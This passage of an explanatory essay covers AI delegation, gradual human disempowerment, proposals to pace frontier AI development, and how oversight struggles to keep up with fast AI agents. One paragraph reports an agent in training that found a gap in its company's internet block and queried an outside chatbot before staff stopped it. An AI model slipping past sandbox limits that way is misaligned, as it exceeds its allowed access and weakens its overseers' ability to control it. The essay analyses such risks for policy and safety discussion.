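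Some people also like making their own decisions. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz found that people in a laboratory gave up money to keep control of a choice. This preference matters more for a wedding or a constitution than for a contract for shopping trolleys. People in a town might let AI agents arrange bin collections but still insist on meeting in person to decide whether to close a school.

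### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that decisions to delegate may each be sensible and still add up to something nobody wanted. It claims that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to carry out orders. If AI can fill all these roles, people lose much of the influence that comes from being needed, even if no AI tries to seize power.

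Losing influence in one area could also make people lose it faster in another. If most tax revenue comes from automated companies, for example, a government has less reason to listen to voters and more reason to write laws that suit those companies. Governments that rely on oil money instead of taxes are a partial precedent, although some, such as Norway's, remain democratic.

Slow approval has a similar value, because an official who takes three weeks to answer a request can also refuse it, leak it or ask who it would hurt. Having an AI agent answer instead removes both the delay and those chances to object.

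A common reply is that AI could strengthen people's influence, because if everyone had a loyal adviser, it could warn them that they were losing control and help them organise to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that loyalty to individual users would be enough, because each user may still gain by delegating to AI, regardless of what others do. A shopkeeper whose adviser warns about the long-term effects of automation still has to keep up with the automated shop next door. Advisers might help shopkeepers agree on a common rule, but somebody would have to enforce it.

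Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment among the worst possible outcomes, but they point out that delegation alone doesn't amount to it. People who delegate may keep real decision rights, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains. A ministry that hands permit decisions to an AI agent could keep a way back by having staff decide one case in twenty themselves. That would preserve their skills and show whether the agent's decisions had begun to differ from theirs.

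### Waiting on purpose

Some AI companies now want to add delays to their own work. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI capabilities should grow slowly enough for work on the risks to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes five principles for a law to do this. One is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the period. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

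The rule would add a fixed wait to a process that might otherwise run almost entirely at machine speed. If each model helps build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four, however fast the models run.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, likes Amodei's idea of a waiting period but thinks the period is too short. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that a 60-to-90-day rule starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. They assume that the rule covers every small improvement, which is generous because Amodei's covers only significantly stronger models. A company could also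 keep using its previous model during the wait, so research wouldn't stop.

Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own models. Lifland estimates that the same two milestones would come about two and four weeks later if the company did this throughout the period of rapid progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the car needs to stop. If reaching the dangerous level takes six more generations of models, as Häggström supposes, the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

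OpenAI relies more on reviews than on fixed periods. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by the company's own staff and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. The move to staff use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

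A review can last as long as the problem requires, whereas 60 days may pass without anyone learning much. But a review depends on judgement, and a company behind its rivals has a reason to judge generously. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It acknowledges that developers can't yet make these documents as rigorous as the ones for aircraft or nuclear power. Lifland's group doesn't think such documents are the right way to control the pace at present, and would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator can measure computing power without deciding whether a model is safe.

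OpenAI's records show how long human reactions can take. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the company's internet block and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. At *s* = 100, that delay would equal more than ten days of thinking time. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but a person or program still has to give the order.

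As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, a gap in speed doesn't by itself show that safeguards are inadequate. Existing restrictions may already cover whatever a faster system does, and a company can delay using the system until better restrictions are ready. If the payment system enforced a $100 limit, the agents in Anthropic's market could have bargained a thousand times faster without exceeding it. Speed becomes dangerous when safety depends on someone noticing a problem and reacting in time.

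### What this means for humanlike AI

Developers who limit an AI to human-style reasoning give up some of its power for safety. There are three common views of how much they give up when counterparts are slow.

Waiting for people and institutions makes a humanlike AI too weak to matter strategically in some plans, such as a single treaty with a government that is in no hurry. The AI still matters in work with many counterparts, in persuasion, and when events move faster than human analysts. A company with 20,000 neglected contracts could gain a great deal from an adviser no cleverer than its best buyer.

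When an AI adviser has to wait for slow people, thinking faster may save little time, but reasoning better than a human can still make a large difference. In the ten-round negotiation with human counterparts, a humanlike adviser at *s* = 100 finishes only seven hours later than one that thinks infinitely fast. But a cleverer AI might need fewer rounds. If it needed six, it would finish 44 days sooner, and it might also get better terms.

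Others expect the advantage to go to whoever removes people from decisions first. That is plausible in trading, parts of war and routine purchasing, but much less so where people still make the other side's decisions, since the principal that delegated alone saved only 8% of its time. The first to delegate also makes the early mistakes, and rivals can learn from them.

With delegation, a humanlike AI would lose little time to a cleverer rival, because saving four rounds between two agents at *s* = 100 saves about 13 hours instead of 44 days. The rival could still get better terms, as Opus did against Haiku, and the losing side might not notice. Principals who did notice would want a cleverer agent, so the competition that removes people from decisions would also make it harder to keep AI humanlike.

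The safety case for humanlike AI would weaken as well. It rests on the idea that laws and workplaces already have ways to deal with human failings, but those work at human speed. If an auditor visits once a year, agents running at *s* = 100 do a century of thinking between visits. The auditor could use equally fast agents to check them continuously, but would then have to decide how often a person should check the auditor's agents.
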